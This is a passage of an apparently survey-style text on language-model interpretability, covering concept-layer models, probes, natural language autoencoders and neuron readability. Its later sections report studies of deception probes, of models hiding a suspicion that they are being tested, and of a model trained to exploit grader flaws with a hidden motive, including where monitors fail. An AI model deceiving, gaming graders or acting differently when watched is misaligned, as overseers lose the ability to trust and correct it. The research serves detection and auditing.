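A plausible reason for it is that the list of concepts stays the same length as the model grows, so the layer takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only 4% at 8 billion. But the measurements cover a narrower range than the team's description of "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The computing budgets they list differ by a factor of 17 for models without the layer and 31 for models with it, and the two ranges overlap by only about a factor of ten.

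The team also predicted the validation loss, which measures how badly a model guesses tokens in new text. They predicted 2.61 nats for Steerling, and the result was 2.72. A simpler formula predicted 2.25. The close match shows that developers can plan such a model from small experiments. Measuring how much the concept layer raises the loss at 8 billion parameters would require a second model of the same size, trained on the same text without the layer, and the team doesn't report one.

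The comparison with other companies' models is less direct. The table shows each model's average benchmark scores and its training computation relative to Steerling's. The two columns of scores use different sets of tests.

| Model | Computation | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
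| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Steerling's base model scores about 10% below the average of the other six models, which is respectable for the computation it used. LLaDA is probably the fairest comparison because it is also a diffusion model of about the same size. It scores 10 points higher than Steerling with about twice the computation. After instruction training, Steerling scores 26% below the average of the five models with a score.

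Some of this gap has causes unrelated to concepts: the pretraining text contained little mathematics or code, and the schedule for hiding tokens was too aggressive. Mid-training corrected both, and the score on a test of school mathematics rose from 14% to 44%. The benchmarks therefore rule out a ruinous loss of performance from using concepts, but they aren't enough to tell whether the loss is small or moderate.

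The drop in performance was clearer when the team removed the remainder. They trained a smaller model whose output layer received only the named and unnamed concepts. Its validation loss was much higher throughout, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The team therefore kept the remainder. Steerling's small drop in performance thus depends partly on letting some information bypass the concepts.

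### The layers before the concepts

One objection is that almost all of the model is as opaque as before. In the invented example, we can see that "law" added 3.6 to the logit of "judge", but not why "law" was active. That depends on the 32 transformer layers before the concept layer, and nobody trained their neurons to be readable. Since the concept layer comes just before the output, it may often describe little more than the words the model is about to favour.

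Madsen and colleagues largely accept this and call Steerling "not a fully transparent model". They claim only that it gives checkable answers to particular questions, such as which concepts contributed to a word and which parts of the prompt mattered. To measure the prompt's influence, they compare each token with the blank token that stands in for hidden text during training. The model has learned to treat this token as missing information, so the comparison is more meaningful than one with an arbitrary replacement.

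This reply is partly right. A person can see both ends of the computation, which may be enough to notice that an irrelevant concept influenced an answer. To find out how the model reached a wrong conclusion, they would still need methods for reading the layers in between.

### Readout or cause?

A second objection is that training the concept units to match labels may make them accurate without making the output depend on them. The concept loss rewards a correct "law" value whether or not the rest of the model uses it.

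The usual answer is that Steerling's concepts, unlike a probe, lie on the path to the output. But the remainder weakens this answer. Since ε = h − k̂ − û, the three parts always add up to h again:

k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

If the concept layer wrongly gave "law" a value of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the remainder or the unnamed part would make up the difference, and the output would not change. The decomposition would be just as exact with random concept values. Its exactness follows from algebra, so it isn't evidence that the model relies on its concepts.

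Removing parts of the model gives better evidence. During training, the program drops some of the remainder at random, which pushes the model to put useful information into the concepts. Guide Labs reports that deleting the remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the concepts together carry most of what those tests require. The experiment doesn't separate the named concepts from the unnamed ones, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on the named, readable ones.

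Steering tests a single concept by adding its direction to the model while it generates text. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) did this for 100 concepts while the model continued 20 prompts. A language model rated how strongly the text expressed the concept on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average rose from 0.015 to 0.783 with steering. The score for text quality, on the same scale, fell from 1.63 to 1.37.

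Madsen and colleagues later compared steering with simply putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, using the model as it was after pretraining:

| Method | Concept expressed (0 to 2) | Text quality (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Description in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the text was noticeably worse. Before mid-training, steering often failed for less common concepts. In about a third of cases, the concept's unit stayed near zero however strongly the team added its direction. They traced this to the model's training, which had never included such changes. In mid-training, they therefore added concept directions and rewarded the model for activating the matching unit and choosing words typical of the concept.

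These results show that the directions can control what the model writes. They are weaker evidence about its ordinary behaviour, because the model was specially trained to respond to steering and steering also changes the transformer layers before the concept layer. A more direct test would set one named concept to zero in ordinary text, leave the unnamed part and the remainder unchanged, and check whether the text stopped expressing the concept. Nguyen demonstrates this kind of suppression on a question about a landlord who won't return a deposit, but the test on 100 concepts only adds concepts.

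### A bottleneck for a few concepts

A different compromise is to add a concept layer to an existing language model instead of training a new one, as Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) did in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. For classifying text, they asked ChatGPT for a list of relevant concepts, then scored how well each concept fitted each text using a network that compares sentences. The concept layer learned to predict these scores, and a linear layer turned them into an answer. Accuracy was close to that of ordinary fine-tuned models.

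For writing text, they used far fewer concepts, such as the four news categories world, sport, business and technology. An unlabelled part beside the concept units carries everything else needed for fluent writing, as in Steerling. This part could easily carry the news category too, just as the side channels of other bottleneck models can carry information about their concepts.

Sun and colleagues tried to keep category information out of the unlabelled part by training a classifier to detect the category there, while training that part to make the classifier fail. Steering worked less well when they left this step out. This is stricter than Steerling's independence loss, which only targets linear relationships between the two parts, although a classifier can also miss information stored in some forms.

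Accuracy drops only slightly, but the text was less fluent on some data sets, and each model covers only the concepts of its own task. Madsen and colleagues consider such concept lists much too narrow for training a general language model. The layers before the concepts also remain opaque, as in Steerling.

### Making the whole network sparse

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI addressed those layers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code, without concept labels, while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then connect to only a few others, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons and easier for a person to follow the connections.

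The researchers tested sparse and ordinary models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. Among models of equal general ability, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

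The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. Much later, an attention step (which copies information from one position in the text to another) finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end, where the model produces the matching mark. The model can't match quotation marks if this circuit is removed, but it still can if only this circuit is kept. These tests are much stronger causal evidence than anything published about Steerling's named concepts, and they cover the intermediate steps as well as the last one.

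Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. They had not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The tasks were simple. Circuits for the harder tasks were larger and only partly understood, and people still had to work out what each neuron represented.

Steerling's readable units can't require anywhere near that much extra computation. The model beat LLaMA2 7B on average with about half the computation, and although better training text probably accounts for some of that, it could hardly make up for a hundredfold loss of efficiency. Most of the difference between the two methods comes from how much of the network each makes readable. Steerling has readable units only at the end and leaves the computation in its 32 transformer layers unrestricted, while weight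 sparsity restricts every step.

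## What does a decoder trained on activations show?

Researchers can read an ordinary layer, such as one before Steerling's concept layer, by training a second model, called a decoder, on the layer's activations. The simplest decoder is a probe, which predicts one property from each activation. The newest decoders generate English descriptions of activations.

### The linear probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept takes a weighted sum of the activation h and turns it into a probability:

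p(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe learns only the weights w and the offset b. Training adjusts them on labelled examples until the right labels get high probabilities.

A still simpler method needs no training. It subtracts the average activation of examples without the concept (μ₀) from the average of those with it (μ₁), and uses the difference as the weights, w = μ₁ − μ₀. An activation counts as having the concept if it is closer to μ₁ than to μ₀. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that this method generalized as well as other probes to new kinds of true and false statements, and that its directions had more influence on the model's output.

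A probe can combine units, so a colour probe works equally well on the aligned code, with weights (1, 0), and on the code rotated by 45 degrees, with weights (0.71, 0.71). We therefore can't tell from its accuracy whether a code is disentangled.

The difference in means finds the same direction if all four combinations of colour and size are equally common. In the rotated code, the red objects then average (0.71, 0.71) and the blue ones (−0.71, −0.71). But if every red object is large and every blue one is small, the averages are (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41), and the method picks u₂, which mixes colour with size.

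### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model, so it may get the right answers by learning the task instead of finding them in the activation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well probes can do this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo can't have encoded random tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

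| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The small network was barely better than the linear probe at the real task, but it could memorise almost any tags it was given, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo had sorted words by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Control tasks therefore favour simple probes, but a simple probe can miss a concept that is stored nonlinearly, as when two concepts share one unit.

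### Information the network does not use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data arranged so that properties such as tense did not help. Probes could still read these properties from the networks' activations, largely because the networks started from pretrained word vectors that already contained them.

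*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations. The method trains a linear probe to predict the property, deletes the direction the probe uses from every activation, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the property's most common value. The researchers applied it to the language model BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

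| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Words right before | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 32% | 94% | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Parts of speech and phrase starts were both easy to decode, but only removing parts of speech hurt BERT's word predictions. The result for phrase starts is strong evidence that BERT didn't need that information in linear form to predict words. The drop for parts of speech is a little harder to interpret, because deleting the directions that encode them also deletes anything correlated with those directions.

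Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same reasoning to a safety example. If a probe predicts from a layer whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. But another concept in an earlier layer could cause both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects, so changing the pattern might have no effect on refusal.

### True, or widely believed?

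Labels can also fit more than one concept. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on obvious facts and obvious falsehoods. Every true statement in the training set is also widely believed, and no false one is. Labeling the statements by "true" or by "widely believed" gives the same result, so no amount of such data can separate the two concepts.

Suppose a probe is trained to separate true statements from false ones using a layer with two units. The first unit is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is +2 for widely believed statements and −2 for the rest. If every true statement in the training set is widely believed and no false one is, the only activations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the difference in means gives the weights (2, 4). With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the weights would be (2, 0).

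| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (2, 4) | Score with weights (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, widely believed | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| True, rarely believed | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| False, widely believed | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| False, rarely believed | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |

With the weights (2, 4), the probe correctly classifies all new statements of the kinds it was trained on, but misclassifies every popular misconception and every surprising truth. Testing on held-out data from the same collection can't reveal this. Adding misconceptions to the training set solves the problem only for this one rival concept. Other rival concepts, such as "what the author of the passage believes", need their own examples.

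Denamganaï (2026) had to rule out a rival explanation of this kind in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. The language model Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. Sometimes the hint changed the model's answer, and sometimes it matched the answer the model would have given anyway. A linear probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.73 (guessing gives 0.5).

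But the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to the right one. Checking whether the hinted option was wrong scored 0.82 without any information about the model. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test on questions where all the hints and the model's answer were wrong, which made this check useless. The probe scored 0.84 on these questions. The sample was small (the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.96), but the result is good evidence that the probe had found a trace of the hint's influence.

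### Looking for truth without labels

People can't label statements whose truth they don't know, and their own mistakes would end up in the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". It then trains a probe to minimise

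[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from assigning ½ to every statement. The probe was right about 71% of the time on average across six models and ten datasets, 4 percentage points more often than the models' own answers.

Truth isn't the only property that flips when a statement becomes its negation, though. "Widely believed" does too, and so does "what Alice thinks". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that the objective can't tell such properties apart. Take any way of dividing the questions into two groups, and let f be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. A probe with p(x⁺) = f and p(x⁻) = 1 − f has a loss of

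[f − (1 − (1 − f))]² + min(f, 1 − f)² = 0

This is as low as the loss of a perfect truth probe. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether truth would still stand out to real probes, which can compute only what their layer makes available. They added one of two irrelevant words, "Banana" or "Shed", at random to film reviews. The probes often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by whether the review was positive. When the prompt included a character's opinion, they often sorted by that opinion. The method may still find truth in some models and datasets, but its loss can't be used to tell when it has.

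### Probes in use

Companies and researchers mostly use probes trained on labeled examples. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on simple pairs of honest and dishonest responses by Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the tests. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

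Even a 1% false positive rate is high when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses are deceptive, a probe that catches 97 of them also flags 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of the responses it flags are deceptive. The probe also reacted partly to text about deception, another case of two concepts fitting the same labels.

Results on new kinds of lie are less encouraging. Denamganaï reviews several studies and notes that the deception in the best-known tests is visible in the transcript, so a monitor could catch it by reading. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) gave the probe's scores to a monitor that already read the transcript, and the monitor improved only slightly. In *Liars' Bench*, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested seven kinds of lie. Every detector did worst on lies that couldn't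 be identified from the transcript alone, where a probe would be most useful.

Misuse is easier for probes to detect, because a request for help with a cyberattack is usually visible in the conversation. The main advantage of these probes is that they need little extra compute, since the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that probes trained on short conversations worked poorly on long ones. Fixing this took both new ways of combining the scores of many tokens and more varied training data. They also found that pairing probes with a language model that checks doubtful cases gave the best accuracy for a small amount of compute. Their work led to the use of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini.

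Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also works in two stages. Lightweight classifiers screen all conversations and pass the suspicious ones to classifiers that use more computation. Linear probes help judge the conversations. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Both systems need only a direction that works well enough on the conversations they screen, even if it is not *the* direction for misuse.

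### Translating activations into text

A probe can answer only the question it was trained on. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a decoder that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an autoencoder whose code is a piece of English text. Each step of its training goes as follows:

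1. The target model, which stays fixed, reads a passage, and the program records its activation h at one token in one layer.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives h in place of a word and writes a description z of four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model's layers up to the one in question, reads only the description and computes an estimate ĥ of the activation.
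4. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to bring ĥ closer to h. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error ‖h − ĥ‖².

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

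The objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. To keep them readable, Claude Opus 4.5 first reads passages and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor on these guesses brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty for straying too far from the initial style.

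### What the audits found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to check Claude models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led the team to look for training examples with a translated prompt and an untranslated response, and they found some.

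The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether their content affected the output. Before the model completed a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its activation repeatedly mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the activation. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the attempts.

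The most important use is detecting when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, because it might behave better when it suspects a test. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions for Opus 4.6 contained signs of this suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26% from a standard programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the rate tracks the model's suspicion.

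The percentages are useful mainly for comparing one test with another. A transcript counted as suspicious if any of 50 sampled tokens produced a suspicious description, so the percentages would change with the number of tokens sampled. In a test involving blackmail, the model openly expressed suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. Šekrst and Geld raise a further doubt in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), arguing that a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would respond to the same changes as a belief that the conversation is a test.

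In a harder trial, AI auditors had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that graded its answers, so it did odd things such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, and auditors with other tools found it in less than 3%. When auditors could search the pretraining data, a simple search worked well and the NLA didn't help.

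### Does the text describe the activation?

The descriptions contain many false details, such as a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names and quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking any conclusion by another method.

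Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can contain enough to identify an activation without describing it correctly, so a high reconstruction score doesn't show that the description is correct. Denamganaï proves a version of this. Suppose the verbalizer writes "red" for every blue object and "blue" for every red one, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The reconstruction is as good as it would be with the correct words, but a person who reads the text gets every colour wrong. As with the rotated code, the training objective doesn't favour either version.

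Zhang and Turner came close to this case in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* (2026), where they first trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on implausible guesses. After reinforcement learning, it reached an FVE of 0.68, close to a normal NLA's 0.70, although a language model judged 99.3% of its statements implausible. The normal NLA did better, but only 7.6% of its statements were judged plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning. Nobody checked how reliable these judgements were, so the comparison between the two NLAs is safer to rely on than the percentages themselves.

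*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested individual claims by reversing each one and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. For a released NLA, it detected a worse reconstruction for only about 2% of the prominent specific claims. The reconstructor evidently relies on the gist, so the reward does little to correct the details.

Denamganaï measured how this affects someone who has to act on the descriptions. A language model read one NLA description per conversation and tried to pick a true account of the conversation from a list. In the easy version, the other accounts described different conversations. In the hard version, they were copies of the true account with one or two claims altered. Some altered accounts look suspicious by themselves, so the hard version is scored by how much the right evidence improves on irrelevant evidence, as a share of the improvement needed for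 a perfect score. For instance, the model's AUROC was 0.563 with a description of another conversation and 0.615 with the right description, an improvement of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%.

| Evidence | Easy version (AUROC) | Hard version | Hard version, true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.97 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA description | 0.86 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Activation, read by a linear probe | 0.86 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

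These results are for Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemma-3-12B, the descriptions closed about 25% of the gap. They were good enough to recognise a conversation but helped little with its details. The verbalizer may not be the only cause of this, since the probe also recovered few details from the activation, which came from a single token near the end.

The experiment with hints shows more clearly that the descriptions leave out information the activation contains. The probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had changed the answer, but none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen mentioned a hint. For Gemma, the probe scored 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.76 on another, but none of the 630 descriptions mentioned a hint.

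### The translator's own knowledge

A verbalizer is a language model, so it may fill gaps in its description with facts from its training or with guesses. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two earlier methods for turning activations into text. On a common benchmark of factual questions, the better method was right 64% of the time with Llama 3, and so was the same model when given the question without the activation.

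Li and colleagues then taught a target model invented people's favourite foods and countries. Verbalizers that hadn't learned these facts never got one right. When the researchers instead taught the facts only to the verbalizer, it gave the correct answer 12% to 50% of the time, although the target's activations couldn't have contained it. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question had at most about ten possible answers.

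NLAs could have the same problem, and it's harder to detect in them because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. In the auditing trial, the target was the model with the hidden motive, so when the verbalizer's descriptions named the fictional study that had taught the model about grading flaws, the name could have come from the verbalizer's own weights. However, an NLA for a later layer of the same model generally didn't mention the grading system, and the layer shouldn't matter so much if the descriptions came only from the verbalizer's weights. In either case, the descriptions can help an auditor find a hidden motive.

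In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that NLAs can reveal knowledge that a model doesn't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, it did better when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the advantage may disappear for stronger models, at least on questions like these.

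Two groups have tried to reduce the false details. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that another model could verify. Using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, but using it for 50 extra steps at the end made them substantially more accurate with few drawbacks. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reconstructor. A standard reconstructor computes a single best estimate of the activation, so two descriptions can receive the same reward even if they fit very different ranges of activations. Chen's version estimates the whole range that fits a description, which slowed the growth of unsupported details without making the descriptions less useful.

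Neither extra training nor any of Bazzani and Mossing's changes made the descriptions better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probes found such information in two other models, so for those models at least, the descriptions leave out something the activations contain.

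## Are ordinary neurons already readable?

A probe or an NLA is a second model, so its readings can reflect its own training as well as the network's. Researchers can avoid this by reading the network's own neurons. They collect the texts or pictures that activate a neuron most strongly and label the neuron with what these have in common. The earliest work on interpreting deep networks used this method. Many researchers later stopped using it on language models because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. But in late 2026, several groups argued that neurons are much more readable than they had seemed.

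### Why neurons are not arbitrary axes

Rotating the code for colour and size loses no information, but as Elhage and colleagues explain, the choice of axes matters if the layer applies a nonlinearity to each unit separately. A common nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. For a small red object (colour +1, size −1), the aligned code is (1, −1), and ReLU turns it into (1, 0). The rotated code is (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The layer therefore passes on different information when its code is rotated, which changes what the network computes. This can make training more likely to line concepts up with units, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

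A transformer contains both kinds of layer. Its residual stream is a running list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. No nonlinearity acts on these numbers one at a time, so their axes have no special status. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, whose hidden units do pass through a nonlinearity separately. In many current language models, neuron i reads the stream x and computes

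aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (vᵢ·x)

Here gᵢ and vᵢ are learned weights, and SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. The first factor is a gate that is close to 0 for most negative inputs. The second factor can be positive or negative, so a neuron can be strongly active with either sign. Researchers call the two signs its poles. The neuron then adds aᵢwᵢ to the stream, where the vector wᵢ is the same for every input.

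### Five concepts in two units

Superposition would work against this alignment. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five quantities into two units and then reconstruct them, applying ReLU only to the five outputs. When the quantities were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

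The pentagon's directions are 72 degrees apart. If one quantity is active at strength 1, a weighted sum along its direction gives 1. The same calculation gives 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from each result and applying ReLU leaves only the active quantity above zero.

This can fail when two quantities are active together. If their directions are 144 degrees apart, each gives only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent quantity between them gives 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction and ReLU, the network outputs only the absent quantity. Two or more quantities are active together in 8% of inputs if each is independently active in 10% of them, and in 81% if each is active half the time. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for rare concepts.

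Larger layers have room for many more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. If real networks use this room, most neurons will respond to several concepts, and researchers will have to look for the concepts' directions instead of reading single neurons, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

The pentagon is evidence about how a layer stores concepts when its units have no nonlinearity, as in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues also built toy networks that computed absolute values in superposition, so neurons can use superposition too, but they thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Finding polysemantic neurons in a real network doesn't show that they use superposition, because rotation alone can produce polysemantic neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives further causes,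 such as storing a concept nonlinearly.

### Labels that change with the text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's label can depend on the texts used to choose it. In questions posted on Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 of BERT's last layer were about the meanings of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, they were about someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

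The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit, but also in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction. They found one in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Units had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text.

This is partly because BERT places each collection in its own region of the activation space, with similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore often neighbours, so they resemble one another even if the direction has no general meaning.

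These units are in BERT's residual stream, where there is little reason to expect a unit to be more meaningful than a random direction. The result is therefore weak evidence against MLP neurons being readable, but relying on one collection of texts to interpret them is also risky.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Cammarata published in October 2026, cites two results from 2023 in which MLP neurons did badly on tests of interpretability. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These scores also depend on the methods used to explain the neurons, so better explanations could raise them without any change to the networks.

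Other evidence was mixed. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained probes that could use only a few neurons. They found signs of superposition in early layers, but also neurons in middle layers that seemed dedicated to a single concept. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that for AlexNet, a 2012 image network, principal components of the activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did.

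### The same picture from different neurons

A network could also be badly organised even if every neuron had a good label. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as one for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. "Entangled" means things that should be independent affect one another. For example, the neurons in an image generator that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background.

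Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting one neuron's activation at every pixel therefore shows everything the neuron does. An earlier project, Picbreeder, had used open-ended evolution to produce a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

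The two networks produced the same picture with very different neurons. The evolved network came close to the ideal of one mechanism for each concept, with little interference between concepts, while the trained network was disorganised. When the researchers varied single weights, the evolved network's picture changed in much more meaningful ways than the trained network's.

Kumar and colleagues call this a toy domain and don't claim that every network trained by gradient descent has the problem. But the experiment shows that well organised and badly organised neurons can produce the same output. It also suggests a weakness in studying neurons one at a time, since two neurons can each have an accurate label and still be needless duplicates. Superposition is usually explained by a shortage of space, which adding neurons would relieve, but this would not necessarily repair a fractured representation.

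### The case for neurons in 2026

In January 2026, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models. Cammarata, who works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, now argues that researchers misread the original evidence.

Much of that evidence came from an image network called InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. Cammarata blames its architecture and the weak tools of the time. After architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data.

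Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one had several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, the smallest networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures, but they did not. This is the strongest part of the argument about images because it directly varies the number of neurons, the supposed cause of superposition.

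The essay also withdraws a well-known example. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car signal that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing "car" in those dog neurons, later neurons would have to combine the dog neurons' activations to recover it. Cammarata now says that none do, and knows of no published circuit that spreads a concept across unrelated neurons and later recovers it.

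Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In this view, many neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures have grown to cover related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The estimates come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

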